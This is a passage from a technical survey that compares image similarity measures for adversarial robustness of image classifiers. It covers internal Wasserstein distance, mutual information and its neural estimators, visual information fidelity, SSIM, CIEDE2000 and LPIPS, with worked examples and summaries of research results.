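*Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) keeps the idea of transport but applies it to small patches, taken at several scales, instead of pixel brightness. A transport plan matches the patches of one picture to those of the other. The distance between two matched patches is the ℓ1 difference between their contents, wherever they sit in the picture. Swapping the left and right halves of a picture therefore gives an internal Wasserstein distance of zero, whereas the Wasserstein distance based on moving brightness between pixels could be large.

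This permits much larger changes than either pixel transport or an ℓp ball. The method can turn a photograph of a volcano into pictures with one or more volcanoes of different shapes and sizes in different places. A person might accept all of them as volcanoes, so the distance suits cases where "similar" means "in the same category". It is less suitable for objects defined by how their parts are arranged, because swapping the two halves of a face would also add nothing to the distance.

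In Wang and colleagues' attack, one network generates altered pictures and a second tries to distinguish their patches from those of the original. The generator learns to fool both the second network and the classifier. This tends to keep the internal Wasserstein distance small, but the attack doesn't set a fixed budget either. It can therefore reveal errors that ℓp attacks miss, but it doesn't define a ball in which to measure robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues also proved that for any ℓp budget, some internal Wasserstein budget that is no larger gives a ball at least as wide. This result describes how much freedom the attacker has and doesn't establish that people would accept the pictures.

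Wasserstein distortion, which Yang Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps some information about position. It computes features of both pictures, such as the responses of small filters, and compares the distribution of their values in a window around each point. The window can be very narrow where exact detail matters, which makes the comparison close to point-by-point. It can be wide where only texture matters, so two patches of grass can match even if no blade is in the same place. In 2025 Johannes Ballé and colleagues used the measure for image compression, where the decoder can replace fine texture with similar texture instead of reproducing it exactly. A robustness test would need a reliable way to choose the windows, since a wide window over a face or a digit could hide a change that matters.

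### Recent work

In 2020, Hu and colleagues described the Wasserstein threat model as much less studied than the ℓp ones, and that still seems true. Work on moving brightness between pixels seems to have slowed since then, and recent research on Wasserstein robustness mostly concerns balls around a whole dataset rather than a single image. Bai and colleagues date the first attack of that kind to 2023.

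Results for the dataset version aren't comparable with those for pixel transport. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) reports 73.85% accuracy on unmodified images for a CIFAR-100 network. Its accuracy fell to 39.43% under the strongest attack when no image could change by more than 8/255 under ℓ∞, and to 1.86% when 8/255 limited only the average change across the dataset.

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses transport to move training examples, with a penalty that grows with the distance moved. It notes that a penalty large enough to make the worst change easy to find also keeps the altered examples close to the originals, so adversarial training becomes more like ordinary training and loses much of its benefit.

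## What does mutual information measure between two images?

Mutual information measures how well the pixel values in one image predict the values in the other, whereas ℓp distances compare the values of matching pixels and Wasserstein distance measures how far brightness has to move. Two images can therefore have high mutual information even when their values are very different. For example, a photograph and its negative differ at almost every pixel, but anyone who knows a pixel's value in one can work out its value in the other.

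### Entropy and the joint histogram

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among 256 equally likely grey levels has 8 bits, and an outcome known in advance has none. Applying the same formula to the probabilities of pairs of values gives the joint entropy H(X, Y) of two quantities. Their mutual information is

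I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Mutual information is the amount by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If X and Y are independent, their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, so the mutual information is zero. If each determines the other, the joint entropy and both separate entropies are equal, and the mutual information has the same value.

Mutual information is defined for random quantities, but two given images aren't random. The usual solution is to pick a pixel position at random and let X be the value there in the first image and Y the value in the second. The probabilities come from a joint histogram, a table with one row for each value in the first image and one column for each value in the second. Each position adds one to the cell for its pair of values, and dividing by the number of positions turns the counts into probabilities.

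For example, take a strip of eight pixels, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, and switch off the sixth. The joint histogram of the two strips is:

| | Altered strip: 1 | Altered strip: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original strip: 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Original strip: 0 | 0 | 4 |

The original strip has four pixels of each value, so its entropy is 1 bit. The altered strip has three white pixels and five black ones, so its entropy is 0.954 bits. The occupied cells have probabilities of 3/8, 1/8 and 4/8, which give a joint entropy of 1.406 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 0.954 − 1.406, or about 0.55 bits.

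### One strip, four changes

The next table compares this change with three others. Two strips are more alike when their mutual information is higher, up to a maximum of 1 bit here, or when either of the two distances is lower. For the Wasserstein distance, each strip is first divided by its total brightness.

| Change | Altered strip | Mutual information | Wasserstein | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
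| Shift right by one pixel | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 bits | 1 | 2 |
| Invert | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 2 | 2.83 |
| Halve the brightness | ½, ½, 0, 0, ½, ½, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off the sixth pixel | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.55 bits | 0.83 | 1 |

Under mutual information, the inverted strip and the dimmed strip both match the original as well as an exact copy does. The shifted strip gets the lowest possible score, because half of the original's white pixels are now black and half of its black pixels are now white. Under Wasserstein distance, dimming gives a distance of zero and inversion gives the largest distance, since both white bars must move two pixels. Inversion is also the largest possible change under ℓ2, which gives the same distance for dimming the whole strip as for losing one pixel.

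Each measure is insensitive to different changes. Mutual information stays the same when one set of values is consistently swapped for another. Wasserstein distance after normalisation is unaffected by overall dimming and small for short movements, while ℓ2 is small for faint changes anywhere. People would probably accept both the shifted and the dimmed strip as the same pattern, but none of the three measures ranks those two strips as more similar to the original than the other altered strips.

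The score of zero for the shift depends on the width of the bars. Shifting the strip by two pixels, with the last two wrapping round to the front, produces the inverted strip, and the mutual information returns to 1 bit. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a small shift preserves more of the information, but repeating patterns can make a larger shift score higher than a smaller one.

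### Aligning scans from different machines

Ignoring the values themselves is useful in image registration, which means lining up two pictures of the same thing. Doctors who plan radiotherapy calculate the dose from a computed tomography (CT) scan but often see the tumour's outline better in a magnetic resonance (MR) scan. Bone is bright in CT and dark in MR, so the ℓ2 distance between the two scans can be large even when they are perfectly aligned.

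In *Multimodality Image Registration by Maximization of Mutual Information* (1997), Maes, Collignon and colleagues aligned CT and MR brain scans by searching for the rotation and shift that gave the highest mutual information. When the scans line up, the bright CT values of the skull nearly always pair with dark MR values, so the counts in the joint histogram gather in a few cells. Misalignment spreads the counts out. For one pair of scans that began about 20 mm and 10° out of line, alignment raised the mutual information from 0.46 to 0.89. Nobody had to mark landmarks or outline organs, and most of the solutions differed from the reference alignments by less than one voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel.

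Viola and Wells (1997), in *Alignment by Maximization of Mutual Information*, described the problem with an equation:

v(T(x)) = F(u(x), q) + noise.

Here u is a model of the object, v is the image, and T is the movement that matches points of the model to points of the image. F describes how the object's properties determine brightness, and q stands for everything else that affects it, such as the lighting. F and q are usually unknown and hard to estimate. Viola and Wells avoided estimating them by choosing the T that maximises the mutual information between u(x) and v(T(x)). This requires only that the correct alignment makes the image more predictable from the model.

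They used mutual information instead of predictability alone because a blank region is perfectly predictable. A search for predictability could move the model onto an empty background or shrink it to a single point. Mutual information also includes the entropy of the matched part of the image, which raises the score of complex regions that the model also explains.

Viola and Wells tested the search on two MR images from 50 random misalignments, with shifts of up to about a third of the head's width, rotations of up to 28° and changes of scale of up to 20%. It reliably ended within a pixel of the right position. It worked about as well after they applied a quadratic function to one image's pixel values that didn't preserve their order. They also aligned a three-dimensional model of a skull with video images, and succeeded in 78% to 100% of trials, depending on how far out of line the model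 started.

Mutual information can match two photographs of one object under different lighting, even when the bright areas of one are mostly dark in the other. But Viola and Wells also found it easy to produce pairs of photographs with no consistent relationship between the pixel values, which limits their method even in its own field.

Registration requires less of a similarity measure than setting a robustness budget does. Registration compares different alignments of the same two images, so only the position of the maximum matters. When Maes and colleagues added noise to an MR scan, its mutual information with the original fell, but the maximum stayed in the same place. A robustness budget depends on the value itself, which has to mean the same thing from one image to the next.

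Researchers still use mutual information for registration. *Benchmarking Intra-Patient 3D Deformable Multimodal Image Registration* (2026) calls it a strong baseline, and *Surrogate Supervision for Robust and Generalizable Deformable Image Registration* (2025) lists it among the losses researchers have tried for training registration networks. It now has competitors that account for structure. The 2026 benchmark describes MIND-SSC, which records how small patches resemble their neighbours, as a standard choice when tissue has changed shape between scans, and *IMPACT* (2025) reports a shift towards features learned by neural networks.

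### Faults as a measure of similarity

A joint histogram records which pixel values occur together but not where they occur. Scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way therefore leaves their mutual information unchanged. The ℓp distances share this fault, but Wasserstein distance does not.

Maes and colleagues showed that the arrangement of pixels affects how mutual information changes as an image moves, although scrambling both images of a fixed pair in the same way leaves their score unchanged. They took a 256×256 MR image, made a scrambled version by swapping 30,000 random pairs of pixels, and compared each version with rotated copies of itself. Both versions contain the same values, so each has the same mutual information with an exact copy of itself. The ordinary image's score rose smoothly to a single peak as the rotation approached zero, while the scrambled image's score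 had many false peaks.

Mutual information also ignores the order of the grey levels. Randomly shuffling all 256 levels, so that level 17 becomes 203 and level 18 becomes 5, would keep the mutual information with the original at its maximum. But smooth shading would turn into speckle, and the subject might be impossible to recognise.

Mutual information is also not a distance. It increases as images become more alike, and an image's mutual information with itself is its entropy, which differs from image to image. A plain grey image has zero mutual information with every image, including itself.

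Subtracting the score from its maximum doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third strip has the values ⅔, 1, ⅓, 0, ⅔, 1, ⅓, 0. Its four grey levels determine every pixel of both the original strip and the version shifted by one pixel, so it shares 1 bit with each. If the distance were 1 minus the mutual information, the third strip would be at distance 0 from both, but they would be at distance 1 from each other. This breaks the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two images to be no more than the sum of their distances to a third.

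A related quantity, the variation of information, does obey the rule:

VI(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − 2 I(X; Y).

The variation of information adds the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y to the uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. By this measure, the third strip is 1 bit from each of the other two, which are 2 bits from each other. Of the earlier changes, the shift gives 2 bits, inversion and dimming give 0, and the missing pixel gives about 0.86 bits.

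Variation of information is a true metric on ways of dividing pixels into groups, where pixels with the same value belong together, so it obeys the triangle inequality. An inverted strip has the same groups as the original, so the distance between them is zero even though the pictures differ. Like mutual information, variation of information therefore doesn't detect such swaps of values. Maes and colleagues also tried a metric version and a normalised version of mutual information for registration. These sometimes did better than plain mutual information, but the researchers found no clear reason to prefer either.

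Estimates of mutual information also depend on the width of the histogram's bins. Narrow bins make unrelated pictures seem related. Two greyscale pictures of 32×32 pixels give only 1,024 pairs of values, while a joint histogram with 256 bins for each picture has 65,536 cells. Nearly every pair then has its own cell, so each value in one picture seems to go with particular values in the other. Two pictures of independent random noise would appear to share about 5.6 bits, although their true mutual information is zero. With 16 bins for each picture, the estimate would be about 0.17 bits.

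Wide bins hide real differences. With two bins that meet at 0.5, dimming the black and white strip to 40% of its brightness puts every pixel in the lower bin, and the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0. Maes and colleagues avoided this particular problem by stretching each scan's values to fill the available range. They used 256 bins for each scan and did not test other numbers. A three-dimensional scan can supply millions of pairs, so it fills the histogram much better than a small picture does.

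Viola and Wells estimated the probabilities without bins by placing a smooth bump around each sampled value and adding the bumps together. The width of the bumps plays the role of the bin size and still has to be chosen or fitted to the data.

### Visual information fidelity

A measure called visual information fidelity (VIF) applies mutual information to image quality without a joint histogram of pixel values. Sheikh and Bovik (2006), in *Image Information and Visual Quality*, compared how much information the brain could extract from a distorted picture with how much it could extract from the original. This takes three models:

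1. *Natural images.* Filters split the original into subbands, each of which holds detail of one size and orientation. The model treats each filter response as a random number with a bell-shaped distribution, whose variance s² is large near edges and texture and small in flat areas.
2. *Distortion.* The distorted picture's response is the original response multiplied by a gain g, plus noise with variance σ_v². Blur lowers g, and graininess raises σ_v². The method estimates both by comparing the two pictures within a small window around each point.
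3. *The eye.* The visual system adds its own noise, with variance σ_n², to both pictures. This limits how much information even a perfect picture can convey.

The mutual information between the original responses and what reaches the brain then has a simple formula. In the scalar version, which treats each filter response separately, the ratio is

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²s² / (σ_v² + σ_n²)) ÷ Σ log₂(1 + s² / σ_n²),

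where both sums run over all positions and subbands. Sheikh and Bovik's full version models small blocks of neighbouring responses together.

For a single response with s² = 1.5 and σ_n² = 0.1, the logarithm in the denominator is log₂ 16 = 4. Adding noise with variance 0.4 reduces the logarithm in the numerator to log₂ 4 = 2, so VIF is 0.5. If blur halves the response instead, VIF is 0.56. VIF is 1 for an unchanged picture and 0 for one that retains nothing of the original.

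Raising the contrast can push VIF above 1. If g is 1.5 and there is no added noise, the same response scores 1.28, because the signal is stronger relative to the eye's noise. Sheikh and Bovik altered one photograph in three ways, each with about the same mean squared error and therefore about the same ℓ2 distance from the original. VIF was 1.10 after a contrast stretch, 0.10 after heavy JPEG compression and 0.07 after blurring. They interpret values above 1 as a sign that the altered picture looks better than the original, but accept that too much contrast makes a picture look worse on a real screen.

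This makes sense for quality but works less well for similarity, since a visibly altered picture can score higher than an exact copy. Gains and losses can also cancel. In the example above, raising the contrast by half in one region and lowering it by about 35% in another, equally detailed region would bring VIF back to 1. A value of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture is indistinguishable from the original, although *Optimized k-means color quantization of digital images* (2026) interprets it that way.

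VIF is also less general than mutual information from a histogram. *Unifying Analysis of Full Reference Image Quality Assessment* (Seshadrinathan and Bovik, 2008) proves that the score of VIF's predecessor, which has no model of the eye, is −½ log₂(1 − r²) at each point, where r is the ordinary correlation between the two images' filter responses nearby. SSIM, the structural similarity index, also relies on correlation, but it compares pixels instead of filter responses. VIF adds a comparison of contrast, which explains its values above 1. VIF and its predecessor detect only linear relationships, so randomly reassigning grey levels would lower their scores, though it doesn't lower mutual information. They also compare responses at matching positions, so movement lowers their scores too.

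To test VIF, Sheikh and Bovik made 779 distorted versions of 29 photographs, using two kinds of compression, white noise, blur and simulated transmission errors. Between 20 and 25 people rated each picture on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". The researchers fitted a curve to predict the ratings from each measure, then calculated the correlation and the typical error on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Typical error, all distortions | White noise only | Blur only |
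|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (based on mean squared error) | 0.826 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| SSIM | 0.912 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| VIF | 0.949 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

PSNR ranks distorted versions of the same picture in the same order as ℓ2 distance. It predicted people's quality ratings nearly as well as VIF when white noise was the only distortion, but much worse when the ratings covered several kinds of distortion. ℓ2 distance therefore works for comparing amounts of white noise, but it is a poor guide to whether a noisy picture looks better than a blurred one.

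Sheikh and Bovik chose the eye-noise variance by hand after seeing how well different values worked. This could have inflated VIF's results, but VIF beat the other measures at every value they report. The choice of distortions is a more serious limit for robustness research. The distortion model approximates damage as blur plus noise, and four of the five kinds of distortion came from compression, blurring or transmission. None came from an attacker looking for changes that a measure would miss. The raters also judged how visible and annoying the damage was, rather than whether two pictures show the same thing.

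VIF has still been useful for its intended purpose. *Video Quality Assessment* (2024), a survey, lists it among the measures companies use to monitor and control the encoding of most pictures and video sent over the internet. It also reports that for lower-grade material uploaded by users, which often has several kinds of damage at once, learned models predict people's ratings much better.

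## Has mutual information worked as a robustness measure?

Mutual information has helped researchers train classifiers and study how they work, but there is little evidence that it measures similarity well enough to limit an attacker. Robustness research uses it in four ways, which differ in what they compare.

| Use | Information is measured between | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an attacked image similar | Original and altered image | An optional ℓ∞ budget |
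| Setting requirements from human performance | Original and altered image, through VIF | A threshold from experiments with people |
| Designing an attack | Altered image and true label | An average ℓ2 budget |
| Training or studying a classifier | The network's responses and its input, the attack's noise or the label | The usual ℓp budget |

Only the comparisons between an original and an altered image concern similarity.

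### Estimating information with a neural network

Histograms work for single pixel values but not for whole images, because the number of samples they need grows exponentially with the number of values in each sample. In 2018 Belghazi and colleagues proposed MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, which uses a network instead. The network T gives a score to each pair of samples. It sees true pairs, which belong together, and mismatched pairs, which come from shuffling the true ones. Training adjusts T to maximise

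average of T over true pairs − ln(average of exp(T) over mismatched pairs).

With unlimited samples, this quantity can't exceed the true mutual information, and it equals it for the best possible T. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

For example, suppose two fair coins always land the same way, so their mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. Half of the mismatched pairs agree by chance. If T scores pairs 2 when they agree and 0 when they don't, the estimate is 0.57 nats. Raising the score for agreement to 5 brings the estimate to 0.69 nats.

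### An attack that maximises the estimate

MINE needs many pairs of samples, but an attack has only one original and one altered image. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to turn this single pair into many. The first multiplies both images by the same random matrices, each of which compresses an image to 128 numbers. The second uses the classifier's first layer, where each filter produces its own map of an image. One filter's maps of the two images form a true pair, while maps from different filters form a mismatched pair.

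The attack then looks for a change δ to the image x that minimises

c × f(x + δ) − I(x, x + δ),

where I is the estimated information and f is the correct label's lead over its closest rival, or zero once the classifier is wrong. The weight c grows while the attack is failing and shrinks after it succeeds, so the search first fools the classifier and then makes the image more similar to the original. An ℓ∞ budget is optional, and Hsu and colleagues recommend leaving it out.

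The attack fooled the classifier on all 1,000 correctly classified images tested from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. A version with a fixed c also succeeded every time, but its images had lower estimated information (13.69 against 17.14 on CIFAR-10, and 28.28 against 51.29 on MNIST).

Hsu and colleagues also compared their MNIST images with those from projected gradient descent at the same ℓ∞ budgets. They judged by eye, without asking any participants, that their own images looked better, especially at large budgets. The comparison also favours their method, because projected gradient descent maximises its loss within the budget and does not try to keep the change small. A fairer comparison would use an attack that looks for the smallest successful ℓ2 change, such as Carlini and Wagner's.

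The work mainly aimed to improve models that learn without labels, so the researchers reversed the search. They looked for altered images with the *lowest* estimated mutual information that an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, could still reconstruct at least as close to the original as before. Adding these images to the training data cut one autoencoder's error on photographs of house numbers by 73.5%. For another autoencoder on the same photographs, the error fell from 0.00128 to 0.00095 with mutual information and to 0.00100 with cosine distance between first-layer outputs. On MNIST, only mutual information helped. The estimate can therefore be useful in training, but these experiments didn't test whether it matches what people see.

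### What the estimates measure

With random matrices, the exact mutual information has a simple formula. Each compressed number is a random weighted sum of pixel values. When the weights follow a bell curve, the sums for the two images have a correlation of cos θ, where θ is the angle between the images as lists of numbers. For 128 such sums, the mutual information is

−64 × ln(1 − cos² θ).

It therefore depends only on the angle. Dimming a whole image doesn't change the result, and neither does scrambling both images in the same way. It ranks altered images the same way ℓ2 distance does if their pixel values have the same sum of squares as the original's and the angles are below 90°. This version of the method therefore has most of the faults of pixel-by-pixel comparison.

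The estimates are also far from the exact values. With 500 random matrices, the average estimate on CIFAR-10 was 2.32 nats. An exact value of 2.32 would mean an angle of about 79°, which is implausible for two images that look alike. The estimate also depends on the number of matrices. It rose from 1.35 nats with 50 matrices to 2.38 with 800.

The filter version seems to overestimate mutual information instead. The CIFAR-10 network had 96 filters, and a random choice among 96 filters has an entropy of at most ln 96, or 4.56 nats. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so two sets of 96 maps can share at most 4.56 nats, yet the average estimate was 17.14. A true value that high would require at least 28 million filters.

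In the coin example, a small batch of mismatched pairs may include none that agree. The second term then stays at zero however high a score T gives to agreement, and the estimate rises without limit as that score grows. Similarly, about 37% of random shuffles of 96 maps leave no map with its original partner.

Treating the 96 filters instead as a sample from a much larger population would remove the ceiling of 4.56. But McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that small samples can't guarantee large values. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N ≥ 50 independent samples, and that bound holds 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then it is almost always at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 14.1 for 96 samples. They also found an error in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number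 of samples.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that even with the ideal T, the variance of MINE's estimate can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Keeping the variance steady takes about a thousand times as many samples for every additional 10 bits. They also proposed three checks that any estimator should pass:

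- Independent variables should share no information.
- Processing the data shouldn't create information.
- Two independent copies of a pair should share twice as much as one.

None of the tested estimators passed all three checks on images. MINE and similar methods failed the third check when the mutual information was high. *MIST* (2025) applies the same checks to a newer estimator. It compares each MNIST digit with a copy that contains only its top rows, so the estimate should never fall as more rows appear.

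### Are newer estimators good enough?

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) show that neural estimates can be reliable when a few hidden factors account for everything the two variables share. They stop training when the estimate peaks on held-out data, then check how it changes with sample size. In one test, each pair consisted of two different MNIST pictures of the same digit, one rotated and resized and the other covered in noise. The pictures shared only the digit's identity, so their mutual information was log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits.

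The method can need a very large number of samples. About 100,000 weren't enough to estimate 4 bits of mutual information spread over 500 hidden factors. Estimates for noisy CIFAR-10 images were also still rising at about 100,000 samples, unless the estimator started from a network already trained on images.

The MNIST result ignores differences in handwriting and measures only whether the pictures show the same digit, which could be useful for robustness. But 3.13 bits describes the whole collection of pairs, while a robustness budget needs a score for one original and one altered version of it. Better estimates for collections don't supply that score.

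### Could an attacker exploit the estimator?

Song and Ermon point out that an estimate that is wrong by a constant factor can still be useful for maximising information. The point partly defends Hsu and colleagues' attack, which only has to find the most similar image it can, but it doesn't help set a budget, which has to exclude every unacceptable image.

The attack follows the gradient of the mutual information estimate and returns the successful image with the highest estimate it finds, so it tends to select images whose similarity is overestimated. The proof that the search converges assumes that the estimate for a given image stays nearly constant from one step to the next. Song and Ermon's variance result makes that assumption doubtful when mutual information is high.

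If a robustness test allowed every image whose estimated mutual information with the original was above some threshold, an attacker could search for images that pass but look different to people. Hsu and colleagues set no such threshold and didn't test this attack.

### Requirements based on human performance

Visual information fidelity (VIF) uses a fixed model of images and the eye, so it does not require training an estimator for each pair of images. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used VIF to decide how much change a classifier should tolerate. They defined visual change as 1 − VIF, but counted it as zero if VIF was above 1 or if the change was invisible according to another measure, VSNR.

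The researchers applied eight kinds of change, such as blur, frost and noise, to ImageNet photographs, making 1,000 altered pictures of each kind. About 2,000 online participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. Five people judged each altered picture. The researchers looked for the amount of visual change at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. The table gives some of these thresholds, including those from a smaller experiment with CIFAR-10.

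| Kind of change | Tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |

The VIF threshold at which a change affects human accuracy depends on the kind of change, so VIF does not put all changes on one scale of recognisability. People could still recognise cars when blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures, but colour changes affected their accuracy at about half that loss. A single VIF limit for all changes would therefore be too strict for blur or too loose for colour. The thresholds also differ between the two sets of images, and Hu, Salay and colleagues warn against reusing them for a different kind of image.

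The thresholds also depend on how tolerance is defined. A second set marks where people begin to give a different answer from the one they gave for the original, whether or not it was correct. For contrast on ImageNet, that threshold is 0.28 instead of 0.77.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some missed narrowly. Within the tolerated range of noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The requirement allows no drop, although people's accuracy may also have dropped within that range, too slightly for the experiment to detect.

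The study tested natural changes at random settings rather than attacks, and a threshold for the average noisy picture doesn't guarantee that people would recognise the worst one. An attacker could also exploit the rule that a VIF above 1 counts as no change.

A larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of change and 16 categories. It averaged accuracy over the full range of visual change, from none to a complete loss of information, instead of setting a threshold. No classifier matched people over the whole range. Different kinds of noise affected people similarly at the same VIF, so VIF may work as a common scale within a family of related changes. Shen and colleagues accept that VIF doesn't suit geometric changes such as rotations and shifts,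 which ℓp distances also handle badly.

### Attacks that remove information about the label

Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, considered how much an attacker could harm any possible classifier. They let U be the label, X the data and E the attacker's change, and minimised

I(U; X + E), with the average of ‖E‖² at most D.

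Without the limit D, the attacker could subtract the data entirely and leave no information. Mutual information measures the damage here, so the attack still needs a separate measure of the size of the change. Yi and colleagues used ℓ2 for this.

One of their results is that redundancy helps information survive an attack. Suppose U is a single number drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, and the data contain n exact copies of it. If the total attack budget D is below n, the best attack leaves ½ log₂(n/D) bits. With D = 0.25, one copy leaves 1 bit and sixteen copies leave 3. Yi and colleagues argue that neural networks are fragile partly because they compress their input to a few features and discard such copies.

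An attack can also fool a classifier without removing any information about the label. If an attack made every cat look like a dog and every dog look like a cat, an ordinary classifier would always be wrong. But the mutual information with the label would not change, because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it.

### Information inside the classifier

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*, used mutual information to guide adversarial training. An attacked image is a natural image plus the attacker's noise. They argued that the mutual information between the attacked image and the network's output is roughly the information the output shares with the natural image plus the information it shares with the noise. Their training method increases the first and reduces the second. They report better accuracy under several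 attacks, but those attacks stay within ordinary norm budgets, so the method still has the norm ball's flaws as a measure of image similarity.

Their estimates aren't neutral measurements either. At first, the estimators gave only slightly different values for natural and attacked images, so the researchers retrained them to widen the gap, using images that the network classified correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. This may provide a better training signal, but it also makes the estimators partly detectors of successful attacks.

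Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used mutual information to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They concluded that adversarially trained networks extract less information from their input and rely more on shape than on texture. The exact mutual information is useless for this comparison because a network's input completely determines its responses, so for continuous values the two share infinite information. Zhang and colleagues got finite values by sorting the responses into bins or adding artificial noise to them. With added noise, the estimate depends only on the ℓ2 distances between the network's responses to different images, relative to the amount of noise. A lower value therefore means the responses lie closer together, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

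## Can a perceptual distance be designed or learned?

Wasserstein distance and mutual information are general mathematical tools that researchers borrowed to compare images. A more direct approach is to build a distance around human vision. Researchers can base it on explicit rules for what people notice, as in visual information fidelity, or compute it from a neural network's internal responses and check it against people's judgements.

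### Rules for structure and colour

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two greyscale pictures through a small window, usually 11×11 pixels, that moves across both together. If x and y are the contents of the window in the two pictures, SSIM has three parts:

- *Luminance* compares the average brightness μ: 2μ_xμ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²).
- *Contrast* compares the standard deviation σ of the pixel values: 2σ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y²).
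- *Structure* is the correlation between the two sets of pixel values: σ_xy / (σ_xσ_y), where σ_xy is their covariance.

Each part equals 1 when the windows match in that respect. SSIM multiplies the three parts and averages the results over all window positions. Small constants in each fraction keep it stable in dark or flat areas. The score is at most 1, and it can be negative because a correlation can be negative.

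Raising the average brightness by 10% lowers the luminance part of SSIM only to 0.995, while halving the contrast lowers the contrast part to 0.8. SSIM can therefore distinguish between changes that have the same ℓ2 distance. In a well-known example, several altered versions of a photograph of boats have almost the same mean squared error, but SSIM is 0.99 after a uniform shift in brightness, 0.92 after a contrast stretch, 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after heavy JPEG compression.

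SSIM still compares the same positions in both images, so it handles movement badly. When the picture of one-pixel-wide stripes moves sideways by one pixel, the correlation in every window becomes −1, and SSIM falls almost to its lowest possible value.

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM can be low for two images of the same subject and high for images of different subjects. It was 0.36 between a photograph of a horse and its rotated version but 0.89 between photographs of two different animals, so any threshold low enough to accept the rotated horse would also accept the wrong animal. It was 0.95 between a portrait and a version with another actor's face swapped in. Adding random noise to one of the animal photographs and to the portrait gave 0.77 and 0.87, so SSIM was higher between each original and a picture of a different subject than between the original and its own noisy copy.

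CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, deals with colour instead of structure. Equal steps in red, green and blue values don't look equally large to people, so the formula describes each colour by its lightness L, its colourfulness or chroma C, and its hue H. The difference between two colours is

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R × (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)].

The S terms adjust for how sensitive people are to each kind of difference around a given colour, and R corrects for an interaction between chroma and hue in blues. For example, S_C is 1 + 0.045 times the average chroma of the two colours, so raising the chroma of a grey from 0 to 5 gives a difference of about 4.5, but raising the chroma of a vivid colour from 50 to 55 gives only about 1.5.

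Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues used CIEDE2000 in attacks in 2020, letting the attacker make larger changes to colours where people are less likely to notice them. But the formula only compares pairs of colours, so adding up its results over pixels ignores where the changes are. Shifting the black and white stripes by one pixel gives a difference of 100 at every pixel, the same as between pure black and pure white.

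### How LPIPS turns a network into a distance

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pointed out that similarity depends on context. A red circle could be more like a red square or more like a blue circle, depending on what the viewer attends to. Instead of writing rules, they used networks that had already learned another task, such as classifying photographs. Their measure, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), works as follows:

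1. Run both pictures through the same network and record the responses, or activations, at several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers at each position, one for each filter.
2. Divide every list by its length, so that only the pattern of responses counts and not their overall strength.
3. At each position, subtract one picture's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that filter, and add up the squares.
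4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

For example, suppose two filters respond with 3 and 4 at one position in the first picture, and with 4 and 3 in the second. After normalisation the lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second picture's responses were 6 and 8, the contribution would be zero.

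The weights come from human judgements. Participants saw a 64×64 patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. The researchers trained a small extra network to predict each choice from the two LPIPS distances, and adjusted the filter weights to improve the predictions. They kept the main network fixed, so for VGG, one of the three classifiers they used, they fitted only 1,472 filter weights.

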